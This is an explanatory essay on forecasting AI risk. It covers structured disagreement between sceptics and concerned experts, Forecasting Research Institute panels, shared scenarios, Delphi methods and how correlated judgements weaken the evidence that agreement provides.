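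The question about copying and shutdown would do the most to bring the camps together, but its effect would be small. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 points on average, or by about 5 percent. Some popular topics had no value to the median person in either camp, including whether AI would push growth in the United States above 4 percent a year.

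Part of the reason is mathematical, because your present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates you expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can have at most a 10 percent chance of ending up at 1 percent or more, since any higher chance would put that average above 0.1 percent. People who are nearly certain can't expect to change their minds much, whatever the question.

The two camps' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and concerned participants gave 88 percent. Over the next thousand years, sceptics saw a 30 percent chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI, and concerned participants 40 percent. But they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 among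 concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's project is the best evidence that structured disagreement can be worthwhile. After eight weeks, the two sides still disagreed, but they knew that they differed less over whether AI could do great harm than over how soon it could and how well society would respond. People on each side also disagreed about which dangers were most likely. The project did not examine how these different scenarios affected their forecasts, which the institute lists as an open question.

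### Where expert disagreement stands in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the spring of 2026, the experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on many questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median forecaster in each group saw an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

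Next, the panel estimated the chance of an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 and the median member of the public at 35, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The causes forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which cover the security analyst's and the software developer's routes in the grid example.

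Similar medians do not show that the camps of 2022 now agree, because the people are different and an accident that kills 50 is far less severe than extinction. Similar medians can also hide a wide spread of forecasts within a group. If three people in one group expect an event in 2048, 2050 and 2052, and three in another expect it in 2030, 2050 and 2095, both groups have a median of 2050. In its early results, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty.

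One result does suggest that views moved. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, panellists rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This roughly halved the gap between the groups, from 0.36 to 0.17, although nobody had asked them to persuade each other. Events during those months may have brought the groups closer together, which four months of paid argument had failed to do. However, three-quarters of panellists stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

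### Forecasts attached to shared scenarios

A shared scenario can be useful to people who will never agree on its probability, because it lets them answer the same "what if" question. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a six-month pause in leading AI development, tried this in a two-day workshop for about 20 people.

The organisers wrote four scenarios set in 2030 that differed in how quickly AI takes off, whether one developer or several lead, and whether laboratories and countries compete or cooperate. Experts then named developments that would make each scenario more likely and ranked them. For the top twenty or so, the organisers looked for relevant government policies and agreements between laboratories, and turned them into forecasting questions. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional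 forecaster estimated the probabilities.

One comparison concerned policies on AI hardware. The median estimate of the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030 was 51 percent in one case and 68 percent in the other. A policymaker could use a result like this, but on average only five or six people answered each question. If five people say 35, 45, 51, 68 and 80 percent, for example, the median is 51. If someone who says 75 replaces the person who said 45, the median becomes 68. The organisers acknowledged this limitation, describing their forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

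One team also wrote a detailed scenario in which the world pauses AI development. Terrorists use a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians, the scandal leads to an international treaty, and China complies in return for access to computing power. At the time of the pause, China still has no model as good as GPT-4, but Chinese companies actually passed that level well before 2026. That doesn't refute the story, but anyone still using it to compare policies would be relying on an outdated assumption about China's capabilities. A shared scenario therefore needs a set date for someone to check its assumptions.

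The 2026 panel used shared scenarios more simply. Each expert estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and did so twice, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress over the same period.

| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

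Two people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still compare their answers within a row. The forecasters' written reasons suggest that they still disagreed about whether an earlier, smaller disaster would frighten governments into acting, which a scenario exercise would treat as one barrier.

Shared scenarios also create new ways to misread panellists' answers. An earlier survey of the panel offered slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no option for "none of these". It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would later judge each scenario the best fit, and the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities. A panellist who is certain that 60 percent of colleagues will choose "slow" is also certain that "slow" will win, but reporting the answer as a probability makes the panellist look only 60 percent confident. The institute corrected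 its report after critics explained the error, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Estimating alone, talking and estimating again

Sarma and colleagues define the Delphi method as a way to build consensus among experts through repeated, anonymous feedback. At the grid company, each of the four participants would send a coordinator an estimate of the chance of a long blackout, with reasons. The coordinator would return all the estimates and reasons without names, and everyone would revise alone. After two or three rounds, the coordinator would report the median and the remaining spread. The participants would communicate only through the coordinator, so none of them could dominate a discussion.

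In estimate-talk-estimate procedures, people make a private estimate, discuss the question openly, and then make a second private estimate. They can ask each other questions more quickly than in Delphi, but they also know whose opinion they are hearing.

The evidence that Delphi improves accuracy is fairly good. In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright counted 12 experiments in which Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of individual estimates, two in which they were less accurate and two in which they tied. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in five experiments, less accurate in one and tied in two. But many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions. Gustafson and colleagues found in 1973 that people who talked between their estimates did better than people who received only written feedback.

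Two later experiments on factual questions seem to conflict. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) let 144 people revise their answers after seeing what others had said. The answers moved closer together and people became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. Navajas and colleagues (2018) had a crowd of 5,180 answer questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by consensus in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers.

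The results probably differ because the groups of five exchanged reasons, while the 144 people saw only numbers. The groups also didn't influence each other, so their errors could still cancel out. For a course with 30 students, this suggests letting six groups reach agreement separately and then combining their answers, rather than seeking agreement across the whole room. This method may help less with a scenario set in 2035, because no student can prove an answer to the others.

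*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of AI risk with 272 experts. The panel judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, their estimates would imply a chance above 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of at least one such outcome.

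The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies a much lower figure. Its median expert gave a 62 percent chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Together these imply about a 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031. The two studies define harm differently, and the 18 risks surely overlap. Still, each figure comes from a large expert panel, and someone who saw only one might well think the experts had settled the matter.

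### When agreement is evidence of truth

If five people agree that a route to harm is realistic, their agreement is evidence that it is, but the strength of that evidence depends on how they came to agree. Suppose each person has a 0.7 probability of calling a route realistic if it is, and 0.4 if it isn't. One judgement that the route is realistic multiplies the odds that it is by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Five independent judgements multiply them by 1.75⁵, or about 16, which raises an initial belief of 50 percent to 94 percent. If four of the five people are repeating what the first one said, the belief rises only to 64 percent.

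Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. For numerical estimates, if all n people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates.

| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 20 people | 272 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 272 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

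If panelists' errors are even modestly correlated, a panel of hundreds provides about as much information as five independent people. Students who have all read the same introduction to AI risk will share its mistakes. Experts who read the same papers will also share mistakes to some extent, so adding more of them hardly helps.

The wording of a question can also produce agreement, because it can shift everyone's answers in the same direction. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, in a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in …") put it about a million times lower than those who gave a percentage. One of the institute's researchers expected a smaller effect on experts, but the tournament didn't test this.

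People also take cues from their peers. The most informative crux for sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and one of the most informative for concerned participants was whether respected alignment researchers would. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people expect their peers to change their minds only in response to surprising news, which would be sensible. But if ten people change their minds because an eleventh did, an observer who treats these as eleven independent judgements will overestimate the evidence.

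A dominant speaker has a similar effect. Suppose five people have independent estimates, and after the most senior person speaks, each of the others moves halfway towards that person's figure. The group's average now gives the speaker a weight of 0.6 and everyone else 0.1. The average is worth 1/(0.6² + 4 × 0.1²), or 2.5 independent estimates, down from five, although the group now appears to agree more. Deferring can be reasonable when the speaker is more accurate. If the speaker's typical error is half as large as anyone else's, the best weight for that person is 0.5, so the group has deferred only slightly too much. But seniority and fluency are poor guides to who is accurate about events that have never happened.

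Agreement reached through discussion is less independent, but it may rest on better information, as it seems to have done in the groups of five. When the engineer shows the others a photograph of the worn lines, their agreement no longer counts as four separate pieces of evidence, because it now rests on the photograph. The company should then assess how good the photograph is rather than count the people who agree.

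Agreement deserves more weight when it comes from people who started with opposite views. The sceptics and the concerned camp both expected very capable AI by 2100, which is stronger evidence than the same forecast from 22 members of one camp. However, the organisers had given the sceptics a reading list from the other side. Such agreement can also still be wrong. Superforecasters and specialists disagreed about much in 2022, but they agreed that an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was very unlikely.

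### Agreeing on what to do

None of these projects tested whether people acted differently because they had agreed, so commitment to act is the gain with the least evidence. People may also be able to commit to action without sharing a view of the risk. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 1 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32 percent. One sceptic argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of such a disaster is 1 percent or 25 percent, because both are far too high.

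The grid company could take the same shortcut. The software developer wants staff to practise restarting the grid by hand because the undo tool may fail, and the regulator wants it because nobody at the company still knows how. They can schedule the drill without choosing between their scenarios. They need to agree on one scenario only for some decisions, such as how to run a rehearsal.

To test whether agreeing on a scenario adds commitment, the company could split its regional teams at random into two groups. Teams in the first group would each agree on one scenario and then on three actions, while teams in the second would keep their members' separate scenarios and agree only on the actions. Six months later, someone who doesn't know which group each team was in would check whether the drills had taken place.
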